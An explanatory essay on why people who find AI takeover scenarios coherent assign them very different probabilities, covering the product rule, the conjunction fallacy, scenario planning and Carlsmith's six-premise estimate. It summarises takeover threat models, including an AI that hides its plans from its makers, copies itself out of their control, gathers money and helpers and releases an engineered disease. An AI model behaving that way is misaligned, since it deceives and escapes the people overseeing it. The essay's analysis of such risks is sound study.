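# Why people who find AI takeover scenarios coherent disagree about their probability

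## AI takeover scenarios and what a probability for them means

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, with or without human extinction. Computer scientists, company heads and forecasters have given probabilities for it, or for outcomes close to it, that range from zero to above 99%. Some of those who give low probabilities reject the whole idea, while others can explain each step of the argument and find no contradiction in it.

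Two people can agree that each event in a takeover scenario could follow from the one before, yet one may give the scenario a probability of 0.1% and the other 20%. Real disagreements are about this wide. After comparing their reasons at length, two groups of forecasters still had median estimates of 0.12% and 20%.

### A takeover in five steps

A short version of the story goes like this.

1. Developers build capable AI agents, systems that pursue goals over weeks or months and carry out plans with little supervision.
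2. The agents' goals are misaligned: they differ from what the developers intended.
3. The developers do not correct the fault. Their tests miss it, or they see signs of it and press on because a rival is close behind.
4. The agents seek power, in the form of money, computers, copies of themselves or human helpers.
5. Humans fail to stop them, and the loss of control becomes permanent.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) collect the usual reasons for believing these links. A system of any level of intelligence can have any final goal, so intelligence alone will not make an AI share human aims. People also do not know exactly what they want, so they have to aim at proxies such as income per head, which tend to stop matching what people want when they are optimized hard. Almost any open-ended goal makes survival and resources useful, which gives AI agents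 a reason to seek power even if they are neither hostile nor conscious. Growiec and Prettner also describe a quieter way to lose control, in which firms hand their decisions to AI because a firm that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't.

Step 1 concerns future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, as Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

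### Coherent, possible, plausible, probable

Calling the story coherent means only that its five steps don't contradict one another. The story is possible if it is also consistent with the laws of nature and the present state of the world. It is plausible if someone judges it worth taking seriously, so plausibility depends partly on who is judging. Its probability is the degree of confidence it deserves, given everything else that could happen instead.

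People often agree that a takeover scenario has the weaker properties, such as coherence, but disagree about its probability. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, objects that the order of assembly, the temperature and the surroundings must all be right, and that the attempt would more likely fail. Xing is disputing the scenario's probability rather than its coherence.

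Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* reports how the AI researcher Toby Walsh ranks five doomsday scenarios. In one, a superintelligent AI (one that outperforms humans at everything) destroys humanity by means no human could foresee. Walsh calls this scenario the hardest to argue against but ranks it the least plausible of the five.

A scenario's coherence does little to settle its probability, because coherent scenarios are easy to write and most of them exclude one another. Growiec and Prettner describe one future in which an aligned AI runs a fully automated economy for human benefit, another in which a misaligned AI kills everyone at once, and a third in which extinction comes long after the takeover. Many economists expect neither the abundance nor the extinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario summarised in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), has two endings. In both,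 the leaders of a fictional company see signs that their AI is pursuing its own goals. In one ending they vote 6 to 4 to carry on, and humanity loses control. In the other they pause, and humanity keeps control.

Both endings are coherent, and at most one can happen. For any set of futures that exclude one another,

P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ) ≤ 1.

A reader who gives the shared history of *AI 2027* a probability of 10% can give its endings a combined probability of at most 10%, however well each is written. A hundred mutually exclusive futures have an average probability of at most 1%. Takeover itself could still be probable, because many different stories can end in it and their probabilities add up. But finding no flaw in one story is far from enough to assign a probability.

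### Credence and the product rule

The probabilities in this dispute are credences, or degrees of belief in a claim. Someone with a 20% credence in an AI takeover is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing a red ball from an urn in which one ball in five is red.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A). Suppose a commuter changes trains on the way to work. Her first train runs late on 20% of days, and when it runs late she misses her connection half the time. The product rule gives the chance that both things happen on a given day:

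P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

The 50% applies only to late days. Her chance of missing the connection on a punctual day may be tiny, and it is not part of this calculation.

The five steps work the same way, with each probability conditional on all the steps before it:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

A reader who gives every factor a probability of about 72.5% gets a total of 20%, while one who gives every factor 25% gets 0.1%. Both accept each link in the sense that neither finds it far-fetched, so the two readers in the puzzle may disagree without either having made a mistake in logic. They must differ on at least one factor, but the totals alone don't show which.

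### The estimates that people state

Most people outside the field first encountered these probabilities in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had over 150 million views within days (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and estimated the chance that AI could kill all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). This was Hubinger's personal view, not the company's (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*), and he later added that the risk from today's models remains low.

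The reaction had a lot to do with how people interpret a probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would board a plane with those odds. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. The claim also changed as it was repeated. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade" to "this decade", shortening it by about six years. L'Express' *La probabilité que l’IA détruise l’humanité* credits the 10% to Coxon instead of Hubinger.

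Insiders call such a number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express, following the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it. It has no settled meaning. Growiec and Prettner say it typically refers to human extinction within this century. Grey and Segerie also include permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and Scribner reports that speakers use it in all of these senses.

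Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, gave the lowest public figure when he answered the September warnings with "there is a 0% chance" (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, regards any figure as a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as quoted by Scribner. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20% for years. Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios, and in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". If the gossip site RadarOnline reported him accurately in *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AI has a one-in-three chance of killing humanity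 within ten years.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went higher still, telling Scripps News that literally everyone dying is "the most likely outcome". He attached no number, and the phrase requires only that extinction be likelier than each alternative. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?* takes a figure of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, while Scribner gives his figure as 99.99%. The higher figure implies that humanity's chance of survival is one in 10,000 rather than one in 1,000.

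Widely circulated lists of such figures omit most of what a reader would need to interpret them. Grey and Segerie's list runs from Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, at 0% to Yampolskiy at 99.9%, with LeCun below 0.01% and Yudkowsky above 95%. They took it from Wikipedia, the campaign group PauseAI and an academic paper, and warn that many of the people on it gave no timeframe and meant different things by "doom".

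### One name for several questions

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed fixing vague predictions by naming a measurable outcome and setting a deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, applies that standard to the AI estimates. Most of them lack a measurable outcome, a deadline or both, and many also omit the assumptions behind them.

Hinton has given the same probability range for two different outcomes. In December 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, he gave 10% to 20% for human extinction within thirty years. In April 2025, he gave the same range for AI systems taking over, with no deadline, in an interview covered by Nolan in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. A takeover can leave people alive, so someone who gives both outcomes the same number either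 thinks a takeover would almost always kill everyone or means the number only roughly. Hinton's remarks suggest the second. He told CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is reporting a gut feeling. In October, he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He wanted to convey that the danger is serious, just as a one-in-ten chance of rolling over would keep people out of a car.

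Deadlines matter just as much. If the risk were spread evenly over time, Hinton's 10% to 20% in thirty years would come to roughly 3.5% to 7% per decade, well below Hubinger's figure. (The even spread is a simplification, since the risk presumably depends on when very capable systems arrive.) NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that when the BBC asked Hinton in September 2026 about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, he called it "not an unreasonable estimate". Taken literally, the two answers imply that his estimate per decade had risen, though the headline number had hardly changed.

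Probability estimates also depend on what they are conditional on. Growiec and Prettner separate p(doom) from p(doom | TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Suppose that two people both put extinction at 50% if such AI arrives within ten years and at zero if it doesn't. If one gives it a 40% chance of arriving in that time and the other 2%, their ten-year estimates of extinction are 20% and 1%, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. The published arrival dates that Growiec and Prettner list run from 2027 to 2047, so such differences are to be expected.

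A condition can also concern what people do. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". A reader who expects better alignment methods in time, or a ban on superintelligence, can agree with him and still give takeover a low probability.

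Three of the quoted estimates show the effect of leaving all of this unstated. The table's source for Huang's deadline is Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

| Speaker | Words | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, September 2026 | "there is a 0% chance" | extinction | 2030 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | ">10% within the next decade" | death of all humans | about 2036 |
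| Hinton, April 2025 | "sort of 10% to 20% chance" | AI systems take over | none |

One person could consistently believe that there is practically no chance of extinction by 2030, an 11% chance of extinction by 2036, and a 20% chance of a takeover at any time, with or without extinction. The speakers do disagree, and Huang has attacked Hinton's figure as unscientific, which is an objection to stating such numbers at all. But the table doesn't show how much they disagree, because its estimates cover different outcomes and periods.

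Some estimates conflict even after allowing for different definitions of doom. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing all humans by 2036 at more than 10%. That outcome would include the death of a billion people by 2050, so anyone who shares Hubinger's view must also give a billion deaths by 2050 a probability of more than 10%, at least twice the AI systems' figure.

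Estimates also vary widely in surveys that ask everyone about the same outcome. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a survey from December 2024 that asked researchers for the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter answered 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more, some as high as 100%.

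## What makes a scenario seem plausible

People usually decide whether a takeover story makes sense before they estimate its probability. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, which draws on 23 cases of people trying to understand complex situations, describes how people build a narrative one transition at a time, using their sense of what could plausibly come next. Someone hearing the five-step takeover story for the first time probably does much the same. Their impression of the story then often becomes their probability estimate, with very little calculation.

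### Plausibility in scenario planning

Scenario planners write several contrasting futures so that a business or government can test its plans against them. In the most common method, they pick the two factors that seem most uncertain and most influential, set each at a high and a low value, and write a story for each of the four combinations. The values should be extreme "yet still plausible". Planners leave out probabilities because they think estimating them makes people rely too much on the past.

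Scenario researchers have never settled what "plausible" requires. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek et al., 2013) asks for enough evidence to consider a scenario "occurrable", and tries out a set of indications of this on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. This standard is stricter than coherence, but a scenario can meet it without being likelier than its rivals. Researchers in Hamburg use a stricter standard still, calling a climate future plausible only if they expect it to unfold "with appreciable probability" (DKRZ, *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, 2021). *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) offers no checklist. It traces the history of both words and concludes that planners should combine plausibility and probability in more ways instead of choosing between them.

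Two people can both call an AI takeover plausible when one means that it could occur and the other means that it has a real chance of occurring. Most readers may not separate the two meanings. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 university graduates diagrams of the factors affecting Covid deaths and British house prices, along with the current figures. They asked some participants for a "probable" high and low value some months ahead, others for "plausible" values, and the rest for "surprising" ones.

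For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000 to £85,000 for "probable", £83,000 to £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 to £213,000 for "surprising", depending on how complex the diagram was. The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was statistically significant for house prices but not for Covid deaths. People did not give wider ranges when the diagrams were more complex, though the researchers had expected them to because each extra cause could turn out differently. The participants were not professional planners, who might distinguish more sharply between the words.

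Plausibility also depends on the reader and the storyteller. *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios* links plausibility to the narrative and its structure, the credibility of the source, and the reader's own worldview and style of thinking. A former OpenAI employee and an anonymous blogger could publish the same takeover story and get different reactions. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an insider may know things that outsiders don't, but the events in the story are equally probable whoever writes it.

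Stories about the distant future add a difficulty that Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, calls "plausibility squared". Readers must judge what is plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible. To judge whether humans would stop a group of power-seeking AI agents, for instance, readers have to picture the governments, companies and defensive software of a world that already contains such agents. Someone who pictures today's institutions facing future AI will find the takeover easier to believe than someone who assumes the institutions will have advanced too.

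### Whether to attach probabilities to scenarios

Climate scientists have argued for decades about whether a scenario should come with a probability. In 2000, a team working for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate-science body, produced 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions over the twenty-first century. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* presents such scenarios as a way to summarise both what people understand and what they don't. The team maintained that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of the 40.

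The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic, two members of the team that developed the IPCC's emissions scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and there are no repeated trials from which to calculate how often they choose one way or the other.

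Schneider's side also argued on practical grounds that if experts give no probabilities, other people will invent them. Wigley and Raper did so almost at once, in a 2001 *Science* paper that treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a probability range for warming, although the scenario team had warned against reading likelihoods into the set. EDHEC Climate Institute (2025) similarly argues that investors need more guidance on the probabilities of climate scenarios. They can judge the severity of an ordinary financial scenario from decades of market history, but they have no such history for climate change. People reading about AI takeover have even less history to go on.

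Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues later proposed an alternative in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004). They accept that probabilities are useful for well-defined problems but warn that people tend to mistake any published distribution for a true measure of likelihood. They suggest starting from a policy, finding the futures in which it performs badly, and asking how probable those futures would have to be before another policy became the better choice. Applied to AI, this would mean asking how probable a takeover must be to justify a given safety rule. If the threshold were 0.05%, the forecasters at 0.12% and those at 20% could support the same rule, but their disagreement would matter a great deal if it were 5%.

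People read the climate scenarios as forecasts even though the scenarios came without probabilities. In 2026, the scientists preparing scenarios for the next IPCC report wrote that the emissions in the most extreme existing pathway "have become implausible", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) reports that they reached this view partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. President Trump announced that the committee had admitted its projections were wrong. But the pathway's designers had described what would happen if emissions rose very high, without predicting that they would. *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook 2021* (Stammer, Engels and colleagues, 2021) points out that nobody can assess the overall plausibility of the warming deduced from a scenario without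 an assessment of the scenario itself.

### Why detail is convincing

Adding an event to a story can never make the whole story more probable, since the longer version is true only in cases where the shorter one is true too:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

People often judge the longer version of a scenario to be more likely than the shorter one, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known test, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

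Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and this suspension would follow. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion plus the suspension, more than three times as high even though the second prediction required both events.

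The invasion makes the story better because it gives the two governments a reason to break off relations. A reader who thinks the break would follow naturally is judging P(suspension | invasion), which may well be high. But the question was about P(invasion and suspension), which also depends on how likely the invasion is. Readers of takeover stories can make the same mistake. If a story explains that the developers ignored a warning because a rival was two months behind, their decision is easier to understand, but the story now comes true only if there is a warning, a rival and a two-month lead.

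It doesn't follow that the forecasters who read about Poland were the ones who got it wrong. Suppose that the chance of an invasion was 1%, the chance of a suspension after an invasion was 30%, and the chance of one without an invasion was 0.1%. The total probability of a suspension would then be

0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.4%,

and about three-quarters of it would come from the Polish route. Forecasters who never thought of Poland would have said 0.1%, which is much too low. The experiment shows that the two groups' averages can't both be right, but it doesn't show which group was further off. In the same way, a detailed takeover story can correct a reader who had overlooked a route to takeover. That reader should raise their probability of takeover at least as high as their probability of the story.

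Psychologists also disagree about how far the conjunction fallacy is an error in reasoning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer, in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999), argue that many people take "probable" in the Linda problem to mean something like "plausible" or "typical", in which case their answer is sensible. The overlap that Derbyshire and colleagues found between "probable" and "plausible" is consistent with this. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about heart attacks among 100 men instead of asking for percentages, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25%. But 56% of another group still made it when choosing which statement about Linda to bet on. Misunderstanding the word "probable" is also a less convincing explanation for forecasters who were asked for a numerical probability.

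### Imagining and unpacking

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without extra detail. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reports that each group became more inclined to expect the result it had imagined. He found a similar effect in a second experiment, in which students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team.

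Explaining or imagining how something could be true tends to make people more confident that it is. Derek Koehler reviewed research on this effect in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that it arises because people temporarily assume the thing is true. They then notice the evidence that fits, interpret ambiguous facts in its favour and stop looking for alternatives. Having to think through a competing outcome weakens the effect, so readers of takeover stories can spend as long imagining how the developers catch the fault as imagining how they miss it.

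Tversky and Koehler developed a more general account, called support theory, in a 1994 paper of that name. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, s, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People tend to judge an event more likely when it is "unpacked" into separate possibilities, because the list reminds them of cases they had forgotten and makes each one more vivid. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death in the United States. The students attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes, but when other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%.

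The unpacked figures add up to 126%, so unpacking made the students overestimate whichever outcome they were considering. A writer who lists ways for AI to take over, such as cyberattacks, engineered viruses, bribery and blackmail, will probably get a higher estimate than one who just asks about takeover. Listing ways for a takeover attempt to collapse, such as failed tests, whistleblowers, power cuts and rival AI systems, will probably lower the estimate. Someone who has read only one of these lists has reason to distrust their own estimate.

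In chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists and non-specialists to judge how likely various futures for Canada were, including the secession of Quebec, and then taking them through scenarios that led to each one. The futures excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities had to add up to 1. After the exercise, participants' probabilities added up to well over 1, because each scenario had raised their estimate for the future it led to and they had not lowered the others to match.

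Tetlock called people who draw on many different ideas "foxes" and people who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes were usually the better forecasters in his research, but considering scenarios inflated their probability estimates more than it did hedgehogs'. Hedgehogs could reject a story that conflicted with their theory, while foxes tended to find some plausibility in every story. Open-minded people who read one persuasive account of an AI takeover and another of an AI boom may therefore overestimate the probability of both.

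Readers can partly correct inflated probabilities by checking whether they add up to 100%. Suppose a reader gives takeover a 30% chance, a mostly good future under human control 55%, a disaster without a takeover 25% and everything else 40%. These add up to 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 lowers takeover to 20%. The correction is rough because it assumes that the reader inflated every probability by the same proportion.

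### When coherence is evidence

None of this means that coherence is always worthless as evidence. Imagine a detective with 100 equally likely suspects and a poor witness, who names the culprit 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If the witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 1% to 30%. If a second witness, just as poor, independently names Smith too, it rises to

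(0.01 × 0.3²) / (0.01 × 0.3² + 0.99 × (0.7/99)²) ≈ 95%.

Two mistaken witnesses would rarely name the same innocent person, so their agreement is strong evidence of guilt. But if the second witness is only repeating the first, the probability of guilt stays at 30%. If both are naming people at random, it stays at 1%, however well their statements match.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when everything else is equal, the witnesses are independent, and each is somewhat reliable. Agreement can still raise a probability, as it does for the detective, but the degree of coherence alone does not determine how probable the reports are.

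The events in a scenario fit together because an author made them fit, so their coherence is very weak evidence that they will happen. Matching testimony from two witnesses is stronger evidence because it needs a common cause in the real world, such as an event both saw. Agreement among AI researchers could also be much stronger evidence if they reached their views separately, but often they didn't. Hubinger and Coxon had worked at the same company and presumably knew many of the same arguments, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent witnesses. Agreement among sceptics is likewise weaker evidence when they learned their objections from one another.

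### Dismissing a story too quickly

The opposite mistake is to reject a scenario because it sounds like science fiction. Novelists and film-makers choose plots for their drama, so films about hostile machines are almost no evidence about whether real machines will be hostile. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns of a "good-story bias", in which people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from fiction, which favours human heroes and a fair fight. A future in which humanity dies suddenly would make a bad film, so it may seem less realistic than it should. By the same reasoning, people may overestimate the chance of a takeover with a cunning villain.

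H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in a novel of 1914. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist who had read the novel, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same month, and the United States used atomic bombs twelve years later. Wells also wrote about an invasion from Mars. Readers in 1914 could not have worked out which of his ideas to worry about by asking whether they resembled fiction, which is a reason to examine the mechanism behind a story instead.

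People also judge events less likely when they find them hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues, in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), told students about an illness spreading on campus. Students who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought themselves more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vaguer symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought themselves less likely. The difficulty of imagining an illness has no bearing on how contagious it is. Derbyshire and colleagues similarly warn that because people judge plausibility by how well something fits past experience, they can overlook events that have no precedent.

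When asked how an AI system would defeat humanity, people commonly reply that an amateur playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict any of its moves. If they could predict them all, they would play just as well. The analogy shows that a takeover could be possible even if nobody can describe a route to it, but it doesn't show that a route exists. Chess has fixed rules and complete information, and programs have beaten humans in a vast number of games. Nobody has comparable evidence about conflict between AI systems and human societies, where physical obstacles such as the ones Xing raised about assembling a virus could defeat even a very intelligent planner. If capable people searched hard for a workable route and kept failing, that should lower the probability of a takeover somewhat. How much depends on how likely they were to find a route if one existed.

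### Two takeover stories and their critics

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, the most detailed of the well-known takeover scenarios, in April 2025. They described it as their best guess at how the next few years might go and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would come next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They compared the difficulty of the task to that of predicting the course of a third world war, but argued that writing out a whole scenario reveals questions that people miss in abstract discussion.

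AI 2027 did not claim that events would follow its text. The year in its title was its estimate of the most likely single year for the main developments, not the middle of its forecast range, and Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. Even a reader who fully trusts the forecast should give its exact sequence of events a tiny probability, because the probabilities of its many steps multiply. But its dates let readers check the forecast as events unfold, which most takeover stories do not.

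Critics have mostly questioned whether the detail has enough evidence behind it. Ali Farhadi, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to rest on scientific evidence. The blogger titotal examined the model behind the dates and found that one of its growth curves produced very fast progress from almost any starting point. He objected to readers basing major life decisions on weak models, though not to people writing speculative stories.

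Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different problem in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). In the ending where humanity loses control, the AI kills people with engineered biological weapons in 2030. Buterin argues that this ending gives the attacker far better technology but barely improves everyone else's defences. If AI advanced that fast, he argues, people would also have much better ways to detect infections, clean the air and protect their computers. If he is right, the scenario is still coherent, but its last step is less likely. The same criticism applies to many other takeover stories. Its weakness is that defenders have to build and distribute their protection before an attacker strikes.

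Yudkowsky and Soares use a story differently in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle part of their book follows Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic trains to solve hard problems. Sable hides its plans, copies itself out of the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. They say that this is one of many possible routes and that real events would go differently. They consider the route hard to predict and the outcome easy, as with an ice cube in hot water, which will melt even though nobody can say where each molecule will end up.

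This protects the book from the objection that Sable's exact plan is improbable, but it also means the plan can't count as evidence for the outcome. The case for that outcome has to rest on the book's general arguments about how developers train AI and what such systems will come to want. Yet Carroll's experiments suggest that just imagining Sable's success could raise readers' estimates of the probability of takeover, even if they accept that none of the details will come true.

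Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine focuses on the assumption, made in both the story and the argument, that AI progress will be abrupt. Sable becomes dangerous in a sudden leap, so its makers can't learn from weaker systems that fail in similar ways. Collier objects that the book does too little to support this assumption, and that gradual progress would give developers many chances to find and correct faults. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that even with gradual progress, AI systems must at some point first become able to take over, and that safety methods tested only on weaker systems may fail after that. Readers who agree with Collier will assign a much lower probability to step 3, in which developers fail to correct the fault, even if they find the whole Sable story coherent.

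## Multiplying the steps of a takeover scenario

A reader who doubts one step of a takeover scenario can show how much by giving every step a probability, then multiply these to estimate the probability of the whole scenario. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He estimated the probability that misaligned, power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to human civilisation. A permanent loss of control can therefore count even if people survive it.

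### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the ones before it.

1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system (65%).** Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and its model of the world is accurate about what gaining power would achieve. The 65% comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress.
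2. **There are strong incentives to build such systems (80%).** Planning and an understanding of the world help with many tasks. The other 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of narrow systems could do the same work.
3. **It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).** Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many faults. A system could hide its faults by deceiving its makers, though only if it had reason to and they failed to notice.
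4. **Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).** If the first three premises hold, Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to take the risk and put pressure on the others to follow. Against that, he expects smaller accidents to come first, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid losing a trillion dollars.
5. **The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).** A trillion dollars is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is a long way from the end of human control. But a world that has already let things go that far may not recover.
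6. **This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).** The other 5% allows for the possibility that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%,

which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit the premises. He also rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, and in terms of avoiding catastrophe instead of suffering it, and got about the same answer. As he admits, this is a weak check, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

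### How small differences grow

If two people each assess six steps, and one gives every step 90% while the other gives every step 50%, their totals are

0.9⁶ ≈ 53% and 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

Estimates of 90% and 50% for each of six steps differ by a factor of 1.8 individually and by a factor of 34 when multiplied together. With only three steps, the totals would be 73% and 12.5%, roughly a sixfold difference.

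The product of the steps' probabilities changes in proportion to each one. Lowering a step by five percentage points reduces the total by about a twentieth if the step started at 95%, but by half if it started at 10%. The steps with the lowest probabilities therefore deserve the most scrutiny.

Carlsmith tested his own argument by entering low and high estimates for the premises, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Given that variation, his move to more than 10% in May 2022 was a smaller change than it sounds. The notes recording it give no new figures for the individual premises, but raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would give 10.4%. Treating the first two as certain and leaving the other four unchanged would give 9.9%, so he could have roughly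 doubled his estimate without becoming more pessimistic about alignment. In a 2023 essay Carlsmith wrote that he had come to put less weight on his relatively sceptical gut feeling about doom, which may be part of the explanation.

Other people's totals are just as unstable. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* calculates a figure from 11 claims and then discounts it for possible biases. The result had been 3.38% a year earlier, and it rose fivefold partly because the author changed the probabilities of some of the claims, so the two decimal places don't mean much.

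Sensitivity also causes trouble for people who answer 50% because they have no idea. Six answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, which is a confident prediction that there will be no catastrophe. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, looks at a similar model in which several layers of protection must all fail before AI destroys humanity. He argues that someone with no view about the layers should assign doom a higher probability than they might first suppose, because the layers are related to one another.

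### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters for the probabilities of the same six premises. Superforecasters are generalists whose forecasts on resolved questions have been unusually accurate. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians. The table lists them beside Carlsmith's original figures, with a running product for each set.

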